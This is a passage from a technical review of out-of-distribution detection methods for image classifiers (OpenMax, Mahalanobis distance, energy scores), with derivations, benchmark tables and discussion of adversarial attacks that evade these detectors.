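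Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only directions. Cosine distance alone would not have restricted the accepted region, because the logits of A and B point in the same direction.

### Tests on ImageNet

The main experiment used AlexNet, an early deep image network with an accuracy of about 57 percent on ImageNet. The test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary validation images, 15,000 from 360 categories that ImageNet had dropped before its 2012 edition, and 15,000 fooling images. Bendale and Boult processed ten crops of each image, using separate class means and Weibull fits for each crop, and averaged the results.

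OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the plain network, a gain of 12.3 points. The plain network can't reject anything, so it gets all 30,000 unfamiliar images wrong. If the plain network had its usual accuracy on the rest, OpenMax was right on roughly 38,400 images, or 48 percent, and thresholded softmax on about 44 percent. Adding a threshold to softmax therefore achieved much of OpenMax's gain over the plain network.

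OpenMax was better at rejecting fooling images than real photographs of unknown classes. It labelled a subway train, which was not among the 1,000 classes, as a streetcar with probability 0.64, compared with 0.52 for softmax. It also rejected a photograph of a gyromitra mushroom that softmax had classified correctly with probability 0.9991. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances per class made it reject more unfamiliar images, but also more ordinary ones. Revising more than the top ten classes made almost no difference.

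Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of their experiment because they saw no meaningful way to sample them; the result would depend on which pairs of classes one chose. They show only one example, a hammerhead shark that AlexNet classified as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the image, but after a slight blur accepted it as a hammerhead with probability 0.79. They wrote that an attack from hammerhead to great white shark would get through because the two class means are so close. They expected OpenMax to do better with more distant classes, because the attacker would also have to keep the scores of the 999 other classes in proportion.

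### Imitating the class mean

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested how hard that is. Boult is an author of both papers. They put OpenMax on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, with the original settings, and attacked it by choosing a target vector t for the logits and changing the image x to reduce

½ |t − s(x)|²

At each step the attack follows the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixels. It stops when the classifier gives the desired label, or fails after 500 steps. The experiments compared two kinds of target. The extreme target has a logit of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all others. The mean target is m_k, the class mean that OpenMax uses.

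Rozsa and colleagues started the attacks from 12 images: eight photographs that both versions of the network classified correctly, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. For each image, they targeted every other class in turn, which gave 999 or 1,000 targets. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest success rate among the images in each group.

| Starting images | Softmax, extreme target | Softmax, mean target | OpenMax, extreme target | OpenMax, mean target |
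|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 photographs | 99.3–100% | 96.9–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| 2 patterned images | 99.6–99.9% | 95.0–97.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| 2 noise images | 99.0–99.9% | 95.0–96.1% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

OpenMax helped against the extreme target, although most attacks still succeeded, and it made no visible difference against the mean target. The changes to the photographs were very slight in both cases, with average scores of at least 0.988 on a measure of perceived similarity where 1 means identical.

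The design of OpenMax explains both results. A vector of 100 and −100s is far from any class mean, so an attack that moves the logits towards it raises F_k along with the desired logit, and OpenMax shifts score to the unknown class. If the attack moves the logits towards m_k instead, F_k falls to zero as the distance shrinks, and OpenMax stops reducing the logit of the desired class. That class also has the largest logit at m_k, since it had the largest logit in every vector that went into the average. Aiming for m_k therefore both produces the desired class and avoids rejection. In the toy case, an attacker who wants class 1 should aim for A instead of B. Tramèr and colleagues later used the same principle to attack networks with fixed centres.

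The attacker needs only the gradient of the network and a good estimate of the class means, not the Weibull parameters or the gradient of OpenMax. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that averaging the logits of a few correctly classified images would be enough to estimate these means, but they didn't test it.

The study used only 12 images, and running thousands of attacks on them doesn't make up for that. The success rate for the extreme target varied by more than 26 points among the eight photographs alone, so the size of OpenMax's advantage there is uncertain. Rozsa and colleagues also accepted the top class whatever its probability, omitting the original method's confidence threshold ε. In one example, the attack changed the prediction from stingray with probability 0.92 to goldfish with probability 0.29, which a threshold might have rejected. But the attack stops as soon as the label changes.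 Continuing towards the mean would probably raise the confidence, so I wouldn't count on the threshold for much protection.

### What later methods kept

Several successors keep the extreme-value modelling but apply it to other quantities. Yoshihashi and colleagues train a network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, and append the reconstruction features to the logits before computing distances and fitting the Weibull distribution. *C2AE* (2019) applies extreme-value modelling to the reconstruction errors. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) drops class means and distances and fits the Weibull distribution to the logits of the wrong classes. Each training image contributes many data points instead of one distance, so the fit depends less on a few unusual images. Of these methods, only MetaMax works on an ordinary trained network.

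Results for OpenMax have been less favorable in larger tests. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared methods on subsets of ImageNet, using a version of OpenMax that measures cosine distance between embeddings instead of logits. When the known classes were dogs and the unknown ones were things like vehicles and food, they set each method's threshold to let 1 percent of unknown images pass. OpenMax then classified 55 percent of the dogs correctly, against 50 percent for a threshold on the largest logit and 32 percent for softmax confidence. When known and unknown classes were similar and 10 percent of unknown images passed, the three methods scored almost the same, at 55, 52 and 54 percent respectively. OpenMax worked best when fitted to between 250 and 1,000 distances, far more than the original 20, and its settings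 needed tuning for every dataset.

Boult's own later work abandons the Weibull fit. Cruz and colleagues divide the largest logit by the length of the embedding and fit one generalised Pareto distribution for all classes, with no class means at all. They left OpenMax out of their comparison because it was "much worse". Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, returned to class means but replaced the Weibull tails with a Gaussian for each coordinate of the embedding. They give three reasons: a single mislabelled image can dominate a Weibull fit, the number of distances is hard to choose, and one overall distance discards the shape of the class. Their score is the largest logit divided by

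Σ_d |z_d − μ_d| / σ_d

where μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate d in the predicted class. This removes the tuning, but an attacker can still gain by imitating the class mean, because the divisor goes to zero there and the score grows without limit.

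## Embeddings as Gaussian clusters and the Mahalanobis distance

GHOST measures the spread of each embedding coordinate separately. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how the coordinates vary together, and it is more closely related to softmax. If each class forms a Gaussian cluster and all the clusters have the same shape, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a linear layer followed by softmax computes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this relationship to build a detector for trained networks. The Gaussian clusters can't be derived from the softmax layer, so the detector has to estimate their shape from training data.

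### Gaussian clusters produce a softmax

Suppose that class k makes up a share π_k of the data, and that its embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ. This matrix contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair, and here it is the same for every class. Then

log(π_k p(z|k)) = −½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) + log π_k + constant

Multiplying out the first term on the right gives

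−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The part that is quadratic in z is the same for every class. It belongs to the common factor h(z) and cancels in Bayes' rule. The rest is linear in z, so the class probabilities are a softmax with

w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k  and  b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k

Statisticians know this classifier as linear discriminant analysis.

Many Gaussian models are consistent with the same trained last layer. For any covariance matrix Σ, setting each mean to μ_k = Σw_k and making the class shares proportional to exp(b_k + ½ w_kᵀΣw_k) gives a Gaussian model with exactly the same softmax. Knowing the true class shares narrows the choice very little, since ten classes give nine equations, while a covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has 131,328 free entries. The clusters need not even be Gaussian, because softmax does not determine h(z). Lee and colleagues accordingly write only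 that the embeddings "might also follow" Gaussian distributions.

In the toy case, changing the assumed variance reversed the order of A and B, and it also reverses their order by Mahalanobis distance. The means equal the weight vectors if Σ is the identity matrix I and are four times as long if Σ is 4I, but the classifier is the same in both cases.

| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Squared distance to class 1, Σ = I, mean (2, 0) | Squared distance to class 1, Σ = 4I, mean (8, 0) |
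|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.91 | 1 | 12.25 |
| B = (4, 0) | 0.99999 | 4 | 4 |
| C = (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 3.61 | 15.60 |

The distances here are in units of the clusters' spread, so for Σ = 4I the ordinary squared distance is divided by 4.

### The detector

Lee and colleagues estimate the means and the covariance matrix from the embeddings of the N training examples. The mean μ̂_k is the average embedding of class k, and the covariance matrix pools the deviations from all the class means:

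Σ̂ = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i in class k} (z_i − μ̂_k)(z_i − μ̂_k)ᵀ

The confidence score of a new input is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(z) = −min_k (z − μ̂_k)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (z − μ̂_k)

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this score is the log density of the nearest cluster. Like the Gauss-confidence of Hess and colleagues, it can be low for every class at once. Unlike their score, it accounts for the width of the clusters, so multiplying all the embeddings by ten multiplies Σ̂ by a hundred and leaves the distance unchanged.

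Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ̂, the directions along which variations in the embeddings are uncorrelated. Each term is the squared deviation in one direction divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the sum where the variance is 4, but 100 where the variance is 0.01. A small deviation in a direction where the training data hardly vary can therefore add more to the sum than a large deviation elsewhere. For one of the vision transformers they examined, the low-variance directions accounted for most of the detection performance.

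To check the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance. This matched softmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. The result only weakly supports the assumption, because nearest-mean classification works for well-separated clusters of almost any shape. The detector relies on how density falls off around each mean, but accuracy only tests where the boundaries between classes lie.

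The full method has two additions. The first changes each test image x slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇_x M(x))

The method shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the confidence score, the opposite of an adversarial attack meant to lower it. This helps if the score rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and it did help in the experiments.

The second addition is to repeat the fit at several earlier layers and take a weighted sum of the scores. A logistic regression trained on normal and abnormal inputs sets the weights. No softmax directly follows those earlier layers, so the derivation gives no reason to expect Gaussian clusters there.

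### The 2018 results

The table shows how much each part contributes for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. ODIN is an earlier method that uses softmax confidence with temperature scaling and a similar change to the input.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
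| Mahalanobis with changed input | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The basic Mahalanobis score, the only version that reinterprets just the last layer, improved on softmax but did much worse than ODIN. Most of the improvement in the main result came from additions to this score.

Lee and colleagues tuned those additions on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they tested on. Someone deploying a classifier rarely has such a sample, so Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, which require no OOD images. This raised the FPR95 for house numbers from 3.6 to 24.2 percent for the CIFAR-10 network and from 8.1 to 58.1 percent for the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100. They say this version still outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images,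 which is true by FPR95 for 15 of their 18 combinations of network and datasets. The three exceptions all have house numbers as the OOD inputs.

For adversarial detection, they trained the logistic regression on adversarial, normal and randomly noisy versions of a tenth of the test images. The table gives the AUROC for the 34-layer CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack on the classifier | Detector tuned on the same attack | Detector tuned on the fast gradient sign method |
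|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same method in many small steps | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner, which optimises the perturbation | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The strongest competing method at the time, a score based on distances to nearby training examples, reached 0.822 on the Carlini–Wagner attack. These were impressive figures in 2018, but the attacks did not take the detector into account, and none was designed to keep the Mahalanobis distance small. Even for the results in the right-hand column, the detector was trained on one kind of adversarial example before it was tested on the others.

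### Embedding lengths that no Gaussian would produce

The bare last-layer score has had a mixed record since. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet networks on NINCO, a set of OOD images whose makers removed any that showed ImageNet classes. The score's FPR95 was 58.2 percent for a Swin transformer with 87.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31.3 percent for a vision transformer with 84.5 percent accuracy that was trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularisation.

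Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. For a Gaussian cluster, the squared length |z|² has

mean |μ|² + Σ_i λ_i  and  variance Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4m_i²λ_i)

where λ_i is the variance along eigenvector i and m_i is the component of the mean in that direction. In high dimensions this leaves little room for variation. If 1,024 coordinates (the number in the Swin transformer) all had mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the length itself would vary by only about 2 percent.

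Müller and Hein sampled from the Gaussians they had fitted to the Swin transformer's embeddings, and the lengths of the samples stayed close to their averages. The lengths of the real training embeddings varied much more, both between and within classes. Deviations from the class means also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the variances differed between classes, which violates the assumption of a shared Σ. The embeddings of the vision transformer with the good FPR95 fit the Gaussian assumptions much better.

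The mismatch harms detection because the Mahalanobis distance of the Swin transformer's embeddings rose with their length, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The detector therefore accepted OOD images with short embeddings as familiar. Black or single-coloured images often produce short embeddings, which explains why the detector could miss inputs that any person would reject immediately. On 17 types of simple synthetic images, the detector's FPR95 was at least 10 percent for 10 types with the Swin transformer and for 14 with another network.

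Their remedy is to divide every embedding by its length,

ẑ = z / |z|

before estimating the means and the covariance matrix, and again when scoring a new input. This brought the distributions closer to Gaussian and roughly halved the mismatch between class variances in the Swin transformer. The failures on synthetic images fell to zero for both networks. On NINCO, the Swin transformer's FPR95 fell from 58.2 to 31.3 percent.

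Janiak and colleagues also tested the same change on twelve transformers, and Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested it on three ImageNet networks and a small network for each CIFAR dataset. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| Comparison | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 ImageNet networks (Müller and Hein) | 52.7 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
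| 8 CIFAR-100 networks (Müller and Hein) | 62.1 | 52.5 | 44.1 |
| 12 ImageNet transformers (Janiak and colleagues) | 52.7 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| 3 ImageNet networks (Kim and Yoon) | 66.4 | 62.9 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one network (Kim and Yoon) | 51.3 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-100, one network (Kim and Yoon) | 79.9 | 90.7 | 70.3 |

Normalising helped on average in every comparison, by 1 to 20 points. Without it, the Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax confidence on both of Kim and Yoon's CIFAR networks. Normalising improved 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks, and the average gain across all 44 on NINCO alone was 10.9 points. Two of the three exceptions came from the training recipe that already produces well-behaved lengths, and their FPR95 rose from 25.7 to 28.3 percent and from 21.0 to 23.9 percent.

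A better Gaussian fit may not be the whole explanation. Janiak and colleagues divide z by |z|^β, where β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They choose β without OOD data by measuring how many directions the embeddings of familiar inputs occupy locally and how steeply the variances within classes fall off from one eigenvector to the next. This lowered the average FPR95 to 35.3 percent. The rule is partly ad hoc because it picks a peak in the product of the two measurements for some networks and a trough for others.

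Kim and Yoon keep the unit length and use the distances to all the classes. A familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances have a high variance across classes. Adding a multiple of this variance to the score lowered the FPR95 on their ImageNet networks from 47.4 to 44.7 percent. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.60.

Normalising discards the lengths of the embeddings. In the toy case, A, B and C all become (1, 0), so any score computed from the normalised embeddings is the same for all three. The trained last layer still receives the embeddings at their original lengths, so the relation w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k no longer connects the fitted clusters to the network's own softmax. Mahalanobis++ is therefore better understood as a separate density model than as a reinterpretation of the trained layer.

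### Clusters on a sphere

Embeddings of unit length lie on the surface of a sphere, where they can't follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution exactly. The natural counterpart is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is highest at a mean direction μ_k and falls off equally on all sides:

p(z|k) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ_k·z)

Both z and μ_k have length 1. The concentration κ plays the part of an inverse variance: at κ = 0 the density is uniform over the sphere, and a large κ gives a tight cluster. The factor that makes the density integrate to one in d dimensions is

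C_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2−1)(κ))

where I is a modified Bessel function.

If all classes have the same κ and the same share of the data, C_d(κ) cancels in Bayes' rule. What remains, as Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *HYPO*, write it, is

p(k|z) = exp(μ_k·z/τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j·z/τ),  with τ = 1/κ

This is a softmax whose logits are cosines and whose temperature is the inverse of the concentration κ. Gaussian clusters with covariance I/κ and unit-length means give the same softmax when restricted to the unit sphere, because |z|² = 1 there and the quadratic term of the Gaussian is constant.

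In the toy case, all three embeddings have cosines of 1, −½ and −½ with the class directions. With κ = 2 their confidence is 0.91, the same as A's earlier confidence. With κ = 1 it is 0.69, the value that temperature scaling gave A at T = 2. Raising the temperature here means assuming more diffuse clusters.

The spherical reading fits networks that normalise embeddings and weights during training, such as the one by Bai and colleagues. In an ordinary last layer, the weight vectors usually have different lengths, so each class has its own concentration, equal to the length of its weight vector. The factors C_d then no longer cancel, and the biases would have to compensate. The model also assumes that h(z) is constant over the sphere, which has to be checked against the data.

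The discarded length can be informative. In *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) found that odd-looking handwritten digits tend to have short embeddings. They used the embedding's length before any normalisation to separate correct from incorrect predictions. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.84 for an ordinary softmax network and 0.90 for one trained on cosines, although the second network's class probabilities ignore length. They tentatively suggest that an ambiguous image resembles training images with several different labels, which pull its embedding in different directions and leave it near the origin.

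This is compatible with the gains from Mahalanobis++, because ambiguity and unfamiliarity are different reasons for doubt. An ambiguous digit may have a short embedding, while a photograph of an unknown class may have a long one. Scott and colleagues treat each embedding as a von Mises–Fisher distribution and use the embedding's length as the concentration. Training this way cut the ECE relative to other training losses by 40 to 70 percent on three of four datasets. But after temperature scaling, the ordinary softmax network had the lowest ECE.

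### Unrecognisable images with the right label

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied large perturbations that leave the label unchanged, whereas the attacks of 2018 used small ones to change it. The attack lowers the cross-entropy for the original label and pushes the image back out whenever it comes within a set distance of the original. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used an 18-layer network and distances from 1 to 16, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At 16, the change is about as large as the image content.

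The network kept the original label for every image with a confidence of about 1, but people often did not recognise the original class at larger distances. In a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements, they named the right class for 88 percent of images at distance 2.5 and 8 percent at distance 16. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Borji set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5 percent of ordinary images not used to fit it. At every distance from 1 to 16, softmax confidence and the energy score, which is also computed from the logits, flagged none of the perturbed images, while the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer embedding flagged all of them. The ECE was zero because the network was confident and its label still counted as correct. The Mahalanobis distance also flagged 70 percent of house numbers and 98 percent of images from a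 standard small-perturbation attack. Softmax confidence flagged 53 percent of the house numbers and none of the attack images.

Softmax confidence was unlikely to detect this attack, because lowering the cross-entropy raises the confidence. The perfect score of the Mahalanobis distance needs careful interpretation, because the detector flagged every image at distance 1, where participants did about as well as on unaltered images. It was therefore responding to changes this attack makes to the embedding, whether or not the image was still recognisable.

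An adaptive attacker can remove those marks. Borji added the distance to the quantity that the attack minimises:

cross-entropy(x′, y) + λ · d_Maha(x′)

Here x′ is the perturbed image, y is the original label and d_Maha is the Mahalanobis distance. The perturbed image had to stay at a distance of about 12 from the original.

| Penalty λ | Images that kept their label | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by softmax confidence |
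|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

With λ from 0.001 to 0.02, the attack completely evaded the Mahalanobis detector and still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. It evaded a second detector, which Borji had fitted to separate data, equally well, so he concludes that the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's parameters. However, the attacker did know the network and had similar data from which to estimate the means and the covariance matrix.

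The two aims of the attack hardly conflict, because the Mahalanobis distance is zero at the mean of a class and the network normally predicts that class there. This is also why aiming for the class mean defeated OpenMax. The only other requirement is that the image look very different from the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which an 18-layer network of this type usually reduces to 512 coordinates, so a great many images can have almost the same embedding, and any score computed only from the embedding will be almost the same for all of them.

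Adding a Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer made the attack only slightly harder. When the attacker penalised only the last-layer distance, the earlier-layer detector still flagged 22 percent of the images, but penalising both distances reduced both detection rates to zero. The attack also evaded detection on a network trained to resist small perturbations, at λ = 0.001 and with no drop in its success rate.

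The detector's success against the oblivious attack depended on the network. It carried over to a 152-layer ImageNet network, tested on ten of the thousand classes, but on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 1 percent of the images at distance 1 and 50 percent at distance 16. A different detector, which compares only the directions of embeddings with those of nearby training examples, flagged none of the images from the 18-layer network. Mahalanobis++ also discards the length of embeddings, but Borji did not test it, so its performance even against the oblivious attack is unknown.

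The adaptive attack also evaded a variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class, once Borji had corrected the detector's threshold. He had first set the threshold on the same images used to fit the detector. With that threshold, the detector flagged every image under the adaptive attack, but it also flagged 77 percent of fresh, ordinary photographs.

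## Logits as an energy function over inputs

OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detectors use training data to learn where familiar inputs lie. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues proposed a reinterpretation that needs only the logits. They treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised joint density of the input and class, which turns any trained classifier into a model of its inputs. The resulting score, called the energy, takes one line of code to compute and often detects OOD inputs better than softmax confidence. But training on labels doesn't fit this density to the data, and common attacks produce images with lower energy than real ones.

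### A joint density from the logits

Write s_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x. Grathwohl and colleagues define

p(x, k) = exp(s_k(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one over all inputs and classes. Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(s_k(x)) / Z

Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the ordinary softmax, so the classifier stays the same. The word "energy" comes from physics, where states of low energy are the probable ones. The joint energy of an input and a class is minus the logit, E(x, k) = −s_k(x). The marginal energy, or simply the energy, of an input is

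E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(s_k(x))

and therefore log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z for images, but it is the same for every image, so one can rank images by density without it.

This definition sets the common factor h, which softmax leaves undetermined, to the constant 1/Z. In the toy case, this can't give a density over embeddings because the sum of the exponentials grows in every direction away from the origin, so its integral over the plane is infinite and no Z exists. This problem doesn't arise for images because pixel values are bounded.

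### Training the density, or only reading it off

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to maximise log p(k|x) + log p(x), rather than applying this definition to an ordinary classifier. The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The gradient of the second term lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. To draw an image, the procedure starts from noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding a little random noise each time. If the energy is low somewhere without training images, samples gather there and the next updates raise it, which ties the energy to the density of the data.

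The joint training took about 36 hours on one GPU and regularly diverged, so the researchers had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. The network reached 92.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6 percent for ordinary training of the same architecture.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) skips the joint training. It computes E(x) from the logits of an ordinary trained classifier and flags inputs whose energy exceeds a threshold. This version is post-hoc, and the threshold is its only setting. The paper also proposes fine-tuning the network to lower the energy of familiar images and raise that of unfamiliar images from a large auxiliary collection. Fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3 percent, but it changes the weights and requires the auxiliary images.

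### How energy differs from softmax confidence

Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

log max_k p(k|x) = max_k s_k(x) + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore call softmax confidence a biased score. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

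Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the negative energy depends mainly on the largest logit, which it exceeds by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. A fourth embedding in the toy case, D = (2, 3.46), lies on the border between classes 1 and 2. Its logits are 4, 4 and −8, so its confidence is only 0.5, but its energy is −4.69, well below the −2.10 of A. By energy, D is more familiar than A, even though the classifier gives classes 1 and 2 equal probability. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way if the training data contain many inputs like D.

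Liu and colleagues averaged their results over six OOD datasets:

| Training data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.0% | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 35.7% | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 74.6% | 0.774 |
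| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 54.0% | 0.841 |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the FPR95 by 18.03 percentage points but raised the AUROC by only about one point. For house numbers and texture images, the AUROC fell although the FPR95 improved. Much of the gain is therefore specific to the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. On CIFAR-100, the energy score lowered the FPR95 by 6.8 points. The Mahalanobis distance did far better there, though it requires training data and tuning.

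### Does energy track density?

Liu and colleagues write that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The equation log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z does not prove this, because p(x) here is the density that the energy itself defines. The equation would be equally valid with almost any function in place of E(x), whether or not p(x) resembled the distribution of the training data.

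The labels can't settle that question, because adding the same vector v to every weight vector changes no probability but lowers the energy by v·z. In the toy case, with v = (−3, 0):

| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Negative energy, original weights | Negative energy, shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.91 | 2.10 | −0.90 |
| B = (4, 0) | 0.99999 | 8.00 | −4.00 |
| C = (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 1.11 | 0.81 |

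With the original weights, B is the most familiar of the three and C the least. With the shifted weights, the order reverses.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training with cross-entropy lowers the energy of the training data. This is partly true. Suppose a small training step could move the logits of one example freely. It would raise the logit of the correct class y in proportion to 1 − p_y and lower every other logit in proportion to its probability p_j. The negative energy would then change in proportion to

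p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{j≠y} p_j²

This is positive whenever p_y is between one half and 1, so training lowers the energy of examples that the network already classifies with some confidence. But the effect fades as p_y approaches 1, and ordinary training is not designed to raise the energy where there are no data. The joint training uses generated samples to do that.

If energy detected unfamiliar inputs because it approximates density, training the network as a density model should help. The published results point the other way. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

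| OOD inputs | Energy, ordinary network | Log density, joint training | Softmax confidence, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The networks differ in more than their training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the objective's effect. But even within the jointly trained network, softmax confidence did better than the log density on all three datasets.

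A generative model that computes exact densities can also fail as a detector. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, one such model, had an AUROC of 0.05 on house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, because it almost always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. One explanation is that in high dimensions a point can have a high density but lie in a region so small that samples almost never fall there.

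### What weight decay and initialisation settle

In practice, the common shift is less arbitrary than the algebra allows. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights. If w̄ is the average of the K weight vectors in the last layer, then

Σ_k |w_k|² = Σ_k |w_k − w̄|² + K|w̄|²

A common shift changes only the final term, so the penalty is smallest when w̄ is zero. The original toy weights have w̄ = 0 and a total squared length of 12, while the shifted weights have a total squared length of 39. Under plain gradient descent, the cross-entropy doesn't move w̄, so weight decay steadily shrinks it from its initial value. That value is usually small because random weight vectors partly cancel when averaged.

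If w̄ is zero and the biases also average zero, the logits of every input sum to zero. Averaging log p(k|x) = s_k(x) + E(x) over the classes then gives

E(x) = (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)

When the logits sum to zero, softmax removes no information from them, and its probabilities determine the energy completely. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of energy to information that softmax removes by shifting the logits, but that explanation does not apply here. Information is lost only when softmax confidence keeps just the largest probability. Energy uses all the probabilities, and the logarithm gives great weight to the tiny ones.

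This suggests why the score can work without the density theory. An image with the features of a known class may give that class a very high logit and make most other classes extremely improbable. An unfamiliar image may contain weaker versions of those features, enough to put one class well ahead but not enough to make the others as improbable. The network's confidence can still be 0.99, but the image's energy will be higher. This explanation depends on the features the network has learned, so the score may fail on an unfamiliar image that triggers them strongly.

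Liu and colleagues also tried the energy at different temperatures, E_T(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(s_k(x)/T). As T grows, this approaches minus the average logit plus a constant that is the same for every input. The labels don't determine the average logit, so one would expect detection to get worse, and it did as they raised T from 1 to 1,000.

Weight decay doesn't always fully remove the problem. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) call it "logit shift" in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, which studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An earlier detector averaged each node's energy with those of its neighbours, so one extreme value could distort the scores around it. Yang and colleagues retrained the networks with two added penalties, one on differences between nodes in the length of the logit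 vector and one on differences in the sum of the logits. On three citation datasets, with OOD nodes created by altering the links, the average FPR95 fell by 28.4 points. Only the penalty on the sum directly addresses the common shift, so removing that shift may not explain the whole gain.

### Energy-adjusted prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a classifier to produce a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It scores how badly each class fits an input, then uses held-out examples with known labels to find a cutoff that about 90 percent of the true classes' scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is below this cutoff. Ideally the set is larger for harder inputs, but the scores usually come from softmax, so its overconfidence affects them too.

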